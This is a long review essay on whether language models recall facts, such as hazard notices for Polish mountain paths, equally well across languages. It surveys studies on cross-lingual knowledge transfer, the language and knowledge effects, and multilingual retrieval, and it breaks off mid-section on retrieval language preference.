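In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found signs of internal translation in Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. They tested it on 2,862 simple facts, such as the main religion of Thailand, in six languages. At each layer, they checked which word the model would produce if it stopped there. When it answered a Japanese question correctly, the right English word usually ranked first around layer 21, and the Japanese word overtook it only in the last few layers.

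The model Lu and colleagues tested got 21.3% of the answers right. In 21.7% of the errors, the correct word appeared in English in the middle layers but not in the final answer. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) describes the same kind of loss. In the other 78.3% of errors, the right answer was never the model's top choice in English either. Vocabulary was only part of the problem, because the model translated the answer words correctly 56.1% of the time when asked.

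In *Can you map it to English?*, Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2025) changed the representations directly. They took 148 reading questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in English but wrongly in Italian, and copied the representation from a middle layer of the English run into the Italian run. At the best layer, this corrected about 102 of the 148 answers. For about 61 of those 102, copying from an unrelated English question with the same answer letter did not work, so the meaning of the English text must have mattered. But the questions came with a passage to read, so they tested comprehension more than memory. *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026) applies a similar idea to medical facts and examines whether Arabic representations stay close enough to English ones to reach knowledge learned in English.

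*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that even models trained on equal amounts of each language keep a bias towards English, so having more English text in the training data is probably not the whole reason for the detour through English.

A model may know a fact about a Polish path in Polish but not in English. Romanou and colleagues looked at regional questions that leading models answered correctly in either the original language or English, but not both. The models got 61% to 73% of these right only in the original language. Translating internally through English cannot help a model recall a fact that it never linked to English.

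### How two languages drift apart in training

In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) studied how such links form or fail to form. They trained tiny models, with about two million parameters, on thousands of made-up facts about the city or year of a person's birth or death. Two sets of sentence patterns stood in for two languages and shared no words except the names, cities and years.

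The researchers varied the share of facts that appeared in both languages from none to 30%. The remaining facts appeared in only one language, and the researchers tested whether the model could complete them in the other. The models got more than 99% of facts right in the language they had learned them in. In the other language, accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%.

The difference arose early in training. Models that later transferred facts poorly between languages went through a phase in which sentences in the same language had similar representations, almost regardless of content. In models that transferred facts well, sentences about the same city or year had similar representations in both languages. Blum and colleagues attribute this to the order of learning, because a model that learns to tell the languages apart before it learns the facts tends to store the facts separately for each language.

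They measured this with a unification score:

score = average of sim(X, Y) / sim(X, X)

Here X and Y are the model's representations of the same fact in the two languages, and "sim" is how alike they are on average. A score near 1 means changing the language makes little difference to the representation. Across many training runs, the correlation between this score and accuracy in the other language was 0.97. Developers can compute the score from training examples alone, so they could use it early on to pick promising models.

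That correlation does not prove that shared representations cause transfer, since the share of facts given in both languages also tracked accuracy closely. The better evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers changed the training data. They identified two properties of a language that encourage separation:

- **It is informative.** Spanish text mentions Spanish cities more often than German text does, so recognising Spanish helps a model guess the city before it has learned anything about the person. When the researchers added new facts that evened out the cities and years between the languages, transfer improved, even with no fact in both languages. Adding the same number of facts in a way that widened the imbalance made transfer worse.
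- **It is easy to recognise.** With whole words as tokens, almost every token gave the language away. Transfer improved when the researchers switched to single lower-case letters, and got worse again when they put one of the languages in capitals.

Hazard knowledge seems less likely to carry over between languages when the language is a good clue to the place, as it is for Polish mountain paths, where most detailed text is in Polish. Polish and Lithuanian share most of their letters, which may help, but their accents and word endings still make them easy to tell apart.

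The invented languages were far simpler than real ones, and the answers were spelled the same in both, while real place names are often spelled differently across languages. However, Blum and colleagues found a related pattern in four ordinary open models, which gave more consistent answers in languages that shared more tokens with English. The correlation averaged 0.69 and ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 across the models.

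### What a mention in another language is worth

*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (Gaber, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) measured the separation in a larger experiment. The researchers mixed 2,048 invented facts into ordinary training text in two languages. One fact was that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They controlled how often each fact appeared in each language (0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times) and varied its wording.

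They then estimated how much each mention added to accuracy:

accuracy in A = α + β_A × (mentions in A) + β_B × (mentions in B)

The ratio β_B/β_A measures how much a mention in language B helps a model answer in language A, compared with a mention in A. For English and Arabic, the ratio averaged 0.9% across both directions in a model with 360 million parameters, so about 110 mentions in the other language would match one in the language of the question. In a model with 7 billion parameters, it was 5.9%, or about 17 mentions to one. These are rough averages, because the researchers fitted a straight line to a learning curve that flattens out.

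Differences between English and Arabic cannot be the only reason facts fail to transfer. Gaber and colleagues also trained a model on two copies of English that were identical except that each had its own set of tokens. Facts did not measurably transfer between the copies, even at 7 billion parameters. The model had learned much the same structure for each copy but had not connected the matching words.

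Writing Arabic in Latin letters did not help either, so the advantage of a shared script in ECLeKTic may come less from the letters themselves than from names and related words that keep their form and meaning across two languages. Polish and Lithuanian share some of these, but their words for a path, *szlak* and *takas*, are too different to help.

It is also unclear whether making representations more similar would be enough. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) trained 39 one-billion-parameter models that differed in how they split text into tokens. Splitting text more fairly across languages made the representations much more alike in the early and middle layers, but barely changed how much a model gained from training on a second language. This only partially challenges Blum and colleagues, because von Rad and colleagues measured that gain by how well the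 models predicted text. They did find that with the fairer split, models shared more of the mechanisms for recalling individual facts across languages.

Gaber and colleagues tested this more directly by training a model to give equivalent passages similar representations. The value of a foreign mention rose only to 2.5%. Similar representations may indicate that a model has linked two languages, but they may not be enough to create the link.

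### Removing facts from Persian text

Invented facts allow exact counts, but people ask about real facts. The Persian experiment in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* used 500 real facts, 386 about internationally known subjects and 114 about Persian-related ones. The English model had 572 million parameters, and the Persian text had about 60 billion tokens. Researchers at Linköping University made several versions of that text, each with different sentences removed, and trained a separate model on each.

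The model chose from five answers for each fact, so guessing would score 20%. The original English model, which had never trained on Persian, scored 26.0% in Persian, and the researchers used that score as the baseline.

| Persian training text | Right in Persian | Right in both languages | Right in Persian, if right in English | Right in Persian, if wrong in English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
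| None | 26.0% | 15.2% | 27.5% | 24.1% |
| Complete | 46.6% | 31.4% | 59.7% | 32.1% |
| Without sentences containing both subject and answer | 40.0% | 25.8% | 48.9% | 30.1% |
| Without any sentence naming the subject | 32.4% | 20.6% | 39.9% | 24.4% |
| Without a similar amount of unrelated text | 47.2% | 33.4% | 61.6% | 30.1% |

The last column, which the study calls non-transfer, shows whether the removal worked. If a model gets a fact wrong in English but right in Persian, it probably learned the fact from Persian text. Removing only the sentences that stated a fact left non-transfer at 30.1%, perhaps because neighbouring sentences still revealed the answer. Removing every sentence that named the subject lowered it to 24.4%, below the floor and almost the same as for the model with no Persian. The final row shows that removing text did not in itself do harm.

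The fourth row is the real test of transfer, and it shows only a weak effect. The model in that row got 20.6% of the facts right in both languages, but the model with no Persian scored 15.2%, mostly by luck. Of the facts it got right in English, the fourth-row model also got 39.9% right in Persian, compared with 27.5% for the model with no Persian. If the rate of lucky guesses stayed at 27.5%, only about 17% of those facts really transferred. This estimate is rough because some of the English answers must have been lucky too.

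The figures above come from tests with hard wrong answers, such as other large Iranian cities for the birthplace of an Iranian. When the wrong answers were drawn at random, the 39.9% rose to 49.9%. A model can then rule out Berlin or Lima because the name sounds Iranian, without knowing where the person was born. A hazard test could go wrong in the same way if a model can pass it by recognising that Świnica is in Poland, which doesn't help anyone choose between two routes on it.

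Few Persian-related facts transferred from English to Persian. Of those the model got right in English, it also got 25.0% right in Persian, compared with 41.5% for general facts. But that 25.0% is only six of about 24 facts. The model answered just 21.1% of the Persian-related questions correctly in English, which is close to guessing, so it had very little English knowledge to transfer.

The likely reason is that English text rarely mentions these subjects. The median Persian-related subject appeared 284 times in the English training text, while the median general subject appeared about 196,000 times. Transfer was close to the floor for subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions and reached 46% to 51% for those with between 100,000 and 10 million. Even among subjects with more than a million English mentions, the model trained on the complete Persian text scored 82%, against 51%.

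The 17% estimate is weak evidence about current chatbots, which are far larger than the models studied, and English and Persian are a difficult pair with different scripts. Gaber and colleagues found some improvement with size, but even their larger model was small. No one seems to have repeated the Persian removal on a commercial-scale model.

### Is it a missing link or a noisy answer?

Piratla, Jain and colleagues at Google (2025) explain the gap in large models differently. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, they argue that the model usually has access to the fact in both languages but is less confident in one, so its answers in that language vary more.

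One example is the founding year, 1992, of Kreeda Bharti, an Indian sports organisation with a Wikipedia article only in Hindi. If a model could access this fact only in Hindi, its guesses in Hebrew should fall almost anywhere in history. If it were merely unsure, they should scatter around 1992, as Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers did.

To test this more widely, the researchers asked five large models each question ten times per language and combined the answers. Combining more answers brought the results in different languages closer together. For about 90% of the ECLeKTic questions, the remaining difference was no larger than the ordinary variation between correct answers that are worded differently. The gap was also smaller when a model answered more consistently in the source language. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) also reports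 that answers vary significantly more from run to run in lower-resource languages.

This is good evidence that few of the errors come from a complete barrier between languages. It is weaker evidence against a poor link between them, which could itself make a model unsure. Piratla and colleagues say the cause of the extra variation remains unclear, and that their results may apply only to languages well represented in training. Their main measure compares answers between languages, not with the truth, so answers in two languages can match and both be wrong.

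*Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* found that changing the language helped a model recall facts more than repeating the question in the same language did, which suggests that noise is not the whole problem. A majority vote over 13 attempts in the query language got 61.2% of general facts right. When the model could choose which languages to work through, it got 75.0% right with the same number of attempts and about 70% with a single attempt.

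Names seem to be part of the reason. When Piratla and colleagues put the original name into an otherwise translated question, Gemini 2.0 models recovered 60% to 70% of the accuracy they had lost. Bandarkar and colleagues inserted the original name at the start of three open models' reasoning. Accuracy rose by 2.1 points on average when the question and source used different scripts, and by 0.5 points when they used the same one. The two studies' results may differ so much because of the models or the method.

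Names are not always a barrier, though. Models correctly answered a question about Pavagadh, a Hindu holy site, in almost every language, even though Piratla and colleagues found the name on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean.

### Warnings that appear only a few times

The two explanations give different causes, but both imply that a rarely repeated warning is harder for a model to recall in another language. If models store facts separately by language, a few mentions in Polish add almost nothing to what a model can recall in Lithuanian. If the problem is noise, a few mentions leave the model with low confidence even in Polish, and lower confidence in Lithuanian. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), a study of how models match up languages, predicts that matching will be less reliable for rarely mentioned things and for languages with less training data.

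Even for a famous mountain, a model can know a safety fact in one language and miss it in another. The Persian experiment compared transfer with how often the English text mentioned a subject, not with how often it stated each fact. A peak can appear in thousands of trip reports while only three mention the gully that sheds rocks after rain. The model may then recognise the peak in any language and describe it fluently without warning the hiker about the gully.

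Averaging also works less well for warnings than for dates. Guesses scattered around 1992 can still average to the right year, but an answer either includes a warning or leaves it out. If a model mentions the rockfall in three answers out of ten, a majority vote would drop it, and a hiker who asks once has a 70% chance of not seeing it.

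## Is the local fact hidden by the language or missing altogether?

When a chatbot gives a Lithuanian hiker a bad answer about a Polish path, it may have the right information and fail to recall it in Lithuanian, or it may not have the information in any language. Improving the chatbot's Lithuanian would help only in the first case.

A model's accuracy in one language doesn't show whether it lacks a local fact or has learned it but misunderstands the question. Suppose two models each answer 40% of questions about the Polish mountains correctly in Lithuanian. One has learned most of the facts but reads Lithuanian badly. The other reads Lithuanian well but has learned few of the facts. Asking the same questions in Polish or English would help distinguish them, since only the first model should improve much.

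A model can score the same in English and Polish even when the language affects its answers. Models usually understand English better than Polish, which raises their English scores. But they may have learned about Polish mountains from Polish text, which would make those facts easier to recall in Polish. If each advantage were worth eight points, the two would cancel out.

The language effect is the accuracy a model loses when someone asks for the same fact in a different language, and the knowledge effect is the accuracy it loses because it lacks the fact in every language. Several studies from 2026 try to separate the two, and their results at first appear to conflict over which is larger.

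### Allowing for a model's weakness in the language

In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tested about 80 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions in 13 languages, including Polish. The first set has 2,058 questions that need no local knowledge. The second comes from regional benchmarks and covers subjects such as a country's laws, history and customs. The researchers gave the models both sets in the local language and in English.

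They then converted the scores into abilities, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. In its simplest version, each model has an ability and each question has a difficulty. Only the difference between them affects the chance of a right answer:

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. It rises to 73% when ability is one unit higher than difficulty, and to 88% when it is two units higher. This scale allows a fairer comparison between easy and hard questions than percentages do. For example, a drop from 95% to 85% is three times as large in units of ability as a drop from 55% to 45%.

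Each model gets a separate ability for each set of questions in each language, and three measures follow from these:

- **GlobalGap** is the ability in the local language minus the ability in English, on general questions.
- **LocalGap** is the same difference on questions about the local culture.
- **KnowledgeGap** is LocalGap minus GlobalGap.

GlobalGap measures how much worse a model performs in the language in general. LocalGap includes both that weakness and any advantage from asking about local facts in the local language. The difference between the two should therefore be only the advantage.

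| Languages, from least to most digital text | GlobalGap | LocalGap | KnowledgeGap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

In Telugu and Nepali, the average GlobalGap is −1.22. With a gap that size, a model that answers 70% of the general questions correctly in English would get about 41% right in the local language. On the local questions the gap is −0.27, so 70% would fall to about 64%. The KnowledgeGap is −0.27 − (−1.22) = 0.95. The models still did slightly worse on the local questions in the local language, but the drop was far smaller than their general weakness in that language would predict.

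The KnowledgeGap was positive in 98% of model-language combinations. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models often have better access to local knowledge through the local language, but that their poor command of the language hides this. The commercial models they tested, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, answered most of the local questions better in the local language than in English, even without any subtraction.

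This would help a Polish speaker asking about Polish paths. Lithuanian is no more a local language in the Tatras than English is, so the Lithuanian hiker gets no benefit and may still get a worse answer because the model is weaker in Lithuanian.

### Is a translated question equally hard?

The subtraction relies on translation not changing a question's difficulty. Zhang and colleagues checked this by asking native speakers to rate the English translations of the local questions, and dropped those with low ratings. But a faithful translation can still be easier or harder than the original. Suppose people taking an exam must say how many lakes the Dolina Pięciu Stawów Polskich is named after. The Polish question contains the answer, because *pięciu* means five. An English version that keeps the Polish name is accurate but much harder.

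In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested the assumption more directly. They ran about 100 models, all under 20 billion parameters, on two translated benchmarks. One benchmark, Global MMLU, also supplied the general questions in *The Masked Advantage*. They estimated each question's difficulty separately in each language, then checked whether the questions ranked in the same order of difficulty across languages.

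The measure of agreement is 1 when the order is identical and 0 when it is roughly what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.54 for the mathematics benchmark and between 0.51 and 0.66 for the subjects in Global MMLU. Science questions kept their order better than other subjects, which suggests that questions about local life may keep theirs less well. Agreement was lowest between distant languages. The correlation in difficulty was 0.72 between German and Russian on the mathematics questions but only 0.19 between French and Telugu.

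The assumption is therefore wrong for many individual questions. This affects an average over 2,058 questions less, because some become harder in translation and others easier. It matters more for the local sets, some of which are small, such as the Polish one with only 75 questions.

An average would still be wrong if translation biased most questions in the same direction, and the study's design makes this a real concern. The general questions were translated from English into the local languages, and the local questions from the local languages into English. If translation makes questions harder, it lowers the local-language score on the general questions and the English score on the local questions, and both errors increase the KnowledgeGap.

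The size of the errors is hard to estimate. Hupkes and Bogoychev found that models lost between 2% and 34% of their score when tested with machine translation instead of human translation. For a model that scored 34% with human translation, the largest loss in that range would be 0.58 units of ability. Counted twice, that loss would be enough to produce the whole KnowledgeGap. The translations in *The Masked Advantage* are newer and were checked by humans, so the true loss is probably much smaller.

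Guessing is another source of error because the formula doesn't account for it, and a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-option questions right. Suppose a hypothetical model knows the answers to 80% of general questions and 50% of local ones in English, but 50% and 20% respectively in the local language. Its odds of knowing an answer fall by a factor of four for both types of question, so local facts have no special advantage.

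If the model guesses whenever it doesn't know, its scores on general questions become 85% in English and 62.5% in the local language, and its scores on local questions become 62.5% and 40%. The formula converts these scores into a GlobalGap of −1.22 and a LocalGap of −0.92. The resulting KnowledgeGap of 0.31 is due entirely to guessing.

The average gaps in the study are two to three times that size, so guessing probably explains only part of them. It also can't explain why the commercial models did better in the local language on most local questions, since guessing can only make a loss smaller. The advantage of the local language looks real, but *The Masked Advantage* probably overstates it.

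### The same subtraction with exam questions

The exam questions that Romanou and colleagues collected allow a cleaner version of the test. GPT-5.5 translated all of them into English, so the general and local questions were translated in the same direction. Subtracting one group's gap from the other's therefore removes any loss from translation that both groups share.

The table compares region-agnostic questions, which have the same answer everywhere, with region-embedded ones, which depend mainly on local sources. The percentages are averages across languages. The last column is the gap on region-embedded questions minus the gap on region-agnostic ones.

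| Model | Region-agnostic: original language / English | Gap | Region-embedded: original language / English | Gap | Extra local advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1% / 75.5% | 5.6 | 75.2% / 63.3% | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% / 76.0% | 2.7 | 72.5% / 63.4% | 9.1 | 6.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0% / 76.0% | 1.0 | 67.0% / 60.8% | 6.2 | 5.2 |

About half of Gemini's 11.9-point advantage in the original language is therefore unrelated to local knowledge. Claude Opus 4.7's advantage is smaller, and nearly all of it remains.

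All three models did better in the original language even on general questions, whereas every model in *The Masked Advantage* did better on general questions in English, probably because English was the original language there. In both studies, the strong models did better on the untranslated version, which suggests that translation lowers performance.

Translation could still explain some of the remaining five or six points, because local dishes and customs are harder to translate than physics. But region-anchored questions also concern particular places, and the same subtraction gives almost nothing for them (−0.9 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.9 for GPT-5.5 and 0.1 for Claude Opus 4.7). Their answers are in widely available sources. The local language helps with facts that are mainly recorded in it, and hardly at all with well-known facts about the same places.

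Eighteen of the 20 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, instead had higher raw scores in English on questions about particular regions, by up to 11 points. But they were even weaker in the original language on general questions. Qwen 3 32B, for example, scored 2.0 points lower in the original language on regional questions and 7.3 points lower on general ones, which leaves a local advantage of 5.3 points.

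The subtraction gives a positive result for all 19 open-weight models with published scores by question type. This means little for the weakest. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.5% on region-embedded questions in the original language, just above the 25% expected from guessing, so it had hardly any accuracy to lose.

Romanou and colleagues' own comparison is less favourable to the local language. They counted how often a model was right in English but wrong in the original language. For 16 of the 20 open-weight models, this happened more often on regional questions than on general ones, by up to 5.8 points. For the four commercial models, the difference was between −1.5 and 0.9 points. Lucky guesses may partly explain the open-weight result, because they make up more of the right answers on harder questions and a model is unlikely to repeat them in a second language.

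Someone asking about a Polish path might do better in Polish with a strong model but in English with a small open one. The size of the benefit also varies between countries that share a language.

### Questions that models miss in both languages

Models failed some regional questions in both English and the original language. Romanou and colleagues call a question knowledge-dark if a group of 23 models, taken together, did no better than chance on it in either language. Of the region-anchored and region-embedded questions, 13.6% were knowledge-dark. The share was 34.2% for Ghana and 30.0% for Nigeria, the highest among countries with many questions.

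Some of the 23 models may still have known the answer. Most were open-weight, and many of those were small. If all four commercial models and only one other model answered a question correctly, the group would still score below 25%.

For about half of the dark questions from Ghana and Nigeria, the group did significantly worse than chance. Models that lacked a fact would guess and get about a quarter of the answers right. To do worse, they must have tended towards a wrong answer, unless the question or the exam's answer key was faulty. If the same happened with a question about a mountain path, several chatbots would recommend the same dangerous route, and a hiker who compared their answers would be falsely reassured.

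### Nigerian statistics in five languages

*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects by varying the country as well as the language. Native speakers wrote 100 questions about official population and health statistics, such as a country's fertility rate. The researchers asked eight models each question about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, in English and four languages spoken in Nigeria. They used a close equivalent where the exact question would not make sense. The models had to answer without a list of options.

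| Country asked about | Right in English | Right in Nigerian Pidgin | Right in Hausa | Right in Igbo | Right in Yorùbá |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nigeria | 20.1% | 17.5% | 15.1% | 13.2% | 11.2% |
| United Kingdom | 49.2% | 44.9% | 35.2% | 34.2% | 27.5% |
| United States | 50.2% | 44.2% | 35.1% | 33.5% | 26.6% |

In the English column, the models scored about 30 points lower on Nigeria than on the other two countries. The language was the same, so this gap is the knowledge effect. In the Nigeria row, they scored 9 points lower in Yorùbá than in English, which is the language effect. By this measure, missing knowledge lowered scores more than three times as much as the change of language.

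The models got only 20.1% of the questions about Nigeria right in English, so they had few points to lose when the questions switched to Yorùbá. They lost 44% of their correct answers, about the same share as for the UK (44%) and the US (47%). In English, they scored about 60% lower on Nigeria than on the other two countries. The knowledge effect is therefore still larger than the language effect when both are measured as proportions, but the gap is much smaller than it is in points.

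The effect of language also varied widely between models. GPT-5.6 scored 28% on the Nigeria questions in English and 22% in Yorùbá, and Claude Opus 5 scored 28% and 24%. Mistral Large 3 fell from 17% to 2%. The strongest models therefore do only slightly worse in Yorùbá than in English, but much worse on Nigeria than on the UK and US. The best three scored 66% to 79% on the UK and US questions in English, while none of the eight got more than 31% right on Nigeria in any language.

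In these studies, the questions about Britain and America come closest to a Lithuanian asking about Poland, because Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá are neither the local language nor English. Averaged over the four Nigerian languages, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 stayed within 6 points of their English scores on those questions, while Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 lost about two thirds of their English scores. Lithuanian has much more digital text than Yorùbá, so with a strong chatbot the hiker's language may be less of a problem than the model missing the fact.

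### Answering in English

Afolabi and colleagues tested whether models get Nigerian statistics wrong only because they have to write the answer in a Nigerian language. They kept the questions in the Nigerian languages but asked for the answers in English. Accuracy hardly changed, rising by 0.5 points in Pidgin and 1.9 in Yorùbá and falling by 0.9 in Hausa and 0.2 in Igbo.

The models knew some of the Nigerian facts that they missed in Yorùbá. They got 11.2% right when the question was in Yorùbá and 20.1% when it was in English, so the paper goes too far in concluding that a model that misses a fact in Yorùbá does not know it. Keeping the question in Yorùbá but having the models answer in English recovered only 1.9 of the 8.9 points, which means that most of the gap arose earlier, when the model read the question or tried to recall the answer. A Lithuanian hiker would probably gain little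 by typing the question in Lithuanian and asking for a reply in English.

### Missing, or never recalled?

A model can also store a fact but fail to recall it in any language tried. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested for this using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave a model the passage leading up to a fact and had it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. If the model succeeded, they counted the fact as stored. They then asked about the fact in several ways without the passage.

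GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without step-by-step reasoning, they could not reliably recall 26% to 34% of all the facts, and with it they still missed 11% or 12%. The gap between storage and recall was widest for obscure subjects. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages, almost the same share as from the most visited. Without reasoning, it recalled only 63.3% of the stored facts from the least visited pages, compared with 84.6% from the most visited.

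Wrong answers in every language are therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a fact. Neither the knowledge-dark questions nor the Nigerian statistics were checked with a completion test like this. The models may contain some of those facts, and brief reasoning might retrieve them.

Still, the Nigerian figures are much less likely to be in the models than facts from Wikipedia, whose articles circulate widely. The same method could show whether the models contain facts about local hazards. A tester could give a model the first half of an old notice from a park website and see whether it completes the name of the closed path.

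### Culture and statistics

*Afri-MCQA* (Tonja, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion from *NaijaFacts*. Native speakers wrote its roughly 7,500 questions about pictures of everyday culture, in 15 African languages and English. To check how well the models understood the languages, the researchers also used existing tests that need little cultural knowledge, including one on whether a sentence follows from another and one on general knowledge.

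The five models scored 13 to 47 points lower in the African languages than in English on the sentence test, but only about 2 to 20 points lower on the cultural questions. Tonja and colleagues call the first drop a gap in language understanding and the second a gap in cultural knowledge, and conclude that language is the main limitation.

But both numbers measure the effect of changing the language, not missing knowledge. The share of cultural questions a model misses in English is a better sign of missing knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed about 21% when given four options and about 62% when given none, although some of those errors may come from misreading the picture. Its multiple-choice score fell only 2.4 points when the language changed. By the definitions in *NaijaFacts*, the knowledge effect is larger in this study too.

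Its numbers also fit *The Masked Advantage*. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 10.5 points on general knowledge when the language changed but only 2.4 on culture, which leaves a local advantage of 8.1 points. The pictures may explain some of that advantage, since a model can recognise a dish without understanding the question well.

Afolabi and colleagues explain the disagreement differently. They argue that models contain most knowledge of everyday culture, so switching to another language can only impair their use of it, whereas most official statistics are missing from the start. To test this, they asked Claude Opus 5 in English about all 54 African countries. It got 97.7% of the questions about politics right and 95.8% of those about culture, but only 26.0% of those about statistics.

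"Culture" covers very different things in the two studies. Claude Opus 5 did very well on prominent facts, such as capitals, leaders and landmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 38% in English on questions about everyday life without answer options. How prominent a fact is seems to matter more than whether it counts as culture.

Afolabi and colleagues also suggest that the models absorbed so few of the statistics because, although public, they are in tables inside long PDF reports, and models learn mostly from running text. They have not tested this, and the publication dates may be the reason instead. Of the 100 Nigerian answers, 81 come from a survey report published in 2025, which may have been too late for some models' training. The models did no better on questions about the 2006 census, but there were only three.

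### Which kind of fact is a hazard notice?

A closure notice gives a path and a date, and an avalanche bulletin gives a danger level from a fixed scale. Each comes from one authority, often as a table or standard form, and hardly anyone repeats it in ordinary prose. In these ways, they are more like the Nigerian statistics than like customs or famous landmarks. If the comparison holds, most of these notices are missing from what a model learned in training, whatever the language. Those published after its training are certainly missing.

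The comparison may be too pessimistic. The questions about statistics required a particular figure, while a hiker may need to know only that a slope is dangerous. A model that never learned the dates of a closure might still have learned from trip reports that the path crosses loose rock. Some official information also appears in far more places than a table in a survey report does. The mountain rescue number is on hotel websites, in guidebooks and in news stories, so a model has many chances to learn it.

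Standing hazards are more like the exam questions. The dangers of a famous volcano are described in widely available sources, and a strong model handles such facts about equally well in English and the local language, after allowing for its general ability in each. The gully that local guides avoid after rain is more like a region-embedded fact. On questions about those facts, the local language has an advantage of five or six points, and even the best model in the table gets a quarter of the four-option questions wrong.

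Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the cultural questions in English fell from 78.7% to 38% when it had to produce the answers itself instead of choosing from options. Hikers don't give a chatbot options, so multiple-choice exam results probably make models look better informed about local dangers than they would be in a chat. Asking about the gully in Polish may bring out a warning that a Lithuanian question misses, but the chatbot will have to look up the notice to warn about last week's rockfall in any language.

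## Does web search close the gap?

A web search could supply last week's notice, as well as older local facts that the model never learned or can't recall in Lithuanian. For this to work, the search has to return the Polish notice for a question asked in another language, and the model has to base its answer on that notice rather than on something else it found.

Some chatbots may not search at all. In *Web search in Latin America*, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested four models with web search switched on. OpenAI's and Perplexity's models searched for every question, but Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 3 could answer without searching. A model trained on dozens of trip reports about a famous path might answer without searching and miss the notice.

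Kerche and colleagues also describe an experiment by Lertvittayakumjorn and others, who gave Google's Gemini access to Google Search and tested its knowledge of different cultures. Search made its answers slightly more accurate. The rest of the evidence concerns one half of the process or the other.

### How a retriever ranks pages in several languages

A retriever is the part of a search system that scores every page for how well it matches a question and returns the pages with the highest scores. There are three common types:

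- **Sparse retrievers** compare words. The standard method, BM25, gives a page points for each word it shares with the question.
- **Dense retrievers** turn the question into one list of numbers and each page into another, and measure how similar the lists are.
- **Late-interaction retrievers** keep a separate list of numbers for every token. For each token in the question, they find the most similar token on the page, then add up these similarities.

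A sparse retriever can match a Lithuanian question to the Polish notice only by the mountain's name, and only if the hiker spells it the Polish way. A dense retriever can match "takas uždarytas" with "szlak zamknięty" if it was trained to give similar numbers to texts with similar meanings.

In *MLAIRE*, Jang, Hong and colleagues (2026) compared 33 publicly available retrievers of all three types. One of their test sets pools 240 paragraphs, each in the same 12 languages, for a total of 2,880 passages. Each question has 12 correct passages that differ only in language.

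The first score in the table below, nDCG, is high if all 12 versions of the right paragraph are near the top of the list. A version in position *i* earns 1/log₂(*i* + 1) points, and nDCG is the total divided by the best possible total. The second score is how often the version in the query language ranks above the other 11.

| Retriever | Type | Finds the right paragraph in all languages (nDCG) | Ranks the query language first |
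| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 | Sparse | 23.3% | 98.8% |
| Multilingual E5 large | Dense | 69.9% | 99.9% |
| Jina ColBERT v2 | Late-interaction | 89.4% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3 Embedding 8B | Dense | 92.4% | 76.5% |
| PPLX Embed 4B | Dense | 94.9% | 51.5% |

The best possible total for 12 passages is 5.09 points. A retriever that always put the query-language version first and found none of the others would score one point, or about 20%. BM25 scores 23.3%, which is barely higher, so it finds very little in other languages. The best dense retrievers find nearly all the passages.

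All 33 retrievers favour the query language. If language made no difference, the version in that language would rank first about 8% of the time (1 in 12), but even the least biased retriever ranked it first 23% of the time. Retrievers that were better at finding the right content tended to favour the query language less (correlation about −0.4 on this test set).

Jang and colleagues don't treat this preference as a fault. When the same content exists in several languages, it makes sense to show people the version in their own language, which they can read and check. But the Polish notice has no Lithuanian version, so a retriever that strongly favours Lithuanian may return a Lithuanian page about something else.

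That kind of error was common in another of the test sets, which covers 122 languages. BM25's top result was the right passage in the query language for 50% of questions, and a wrong passage in the query language for another 44%. The right passage was always available in the query language, so a notice available only in Polish would be even harder to find. Harrier, a dense retriever that also strongly favours the query language, made the same error for 22% of questions.

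Jang and colleagues suggest that the difference between retrievers comes partly from their training data. Multilingual E5 was trained on questions and passages in the same language, while Qwen3 Embedding's training data included pairs in different languages. But the models differ in many other ways, and nobody has isolated the effect of these pairs.

When a retriever ranked a version in another language first, that language was often from the same broad group as the query language. Jang and colleagues put the Slavic and Baltic languages in one group, so a Lithuanian question about Poland may lead to Polish pages more readily than a Korean question would.

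### English as the second favourite

Park and Lee (2025), in *Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems* (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation), measured the same leaning in a different way. They machine-translated the documents a retriever had returned for a question into one language at a time, ranked them again and recorded how far they rose. A score of 100 would mean that every document rose as far as it could.

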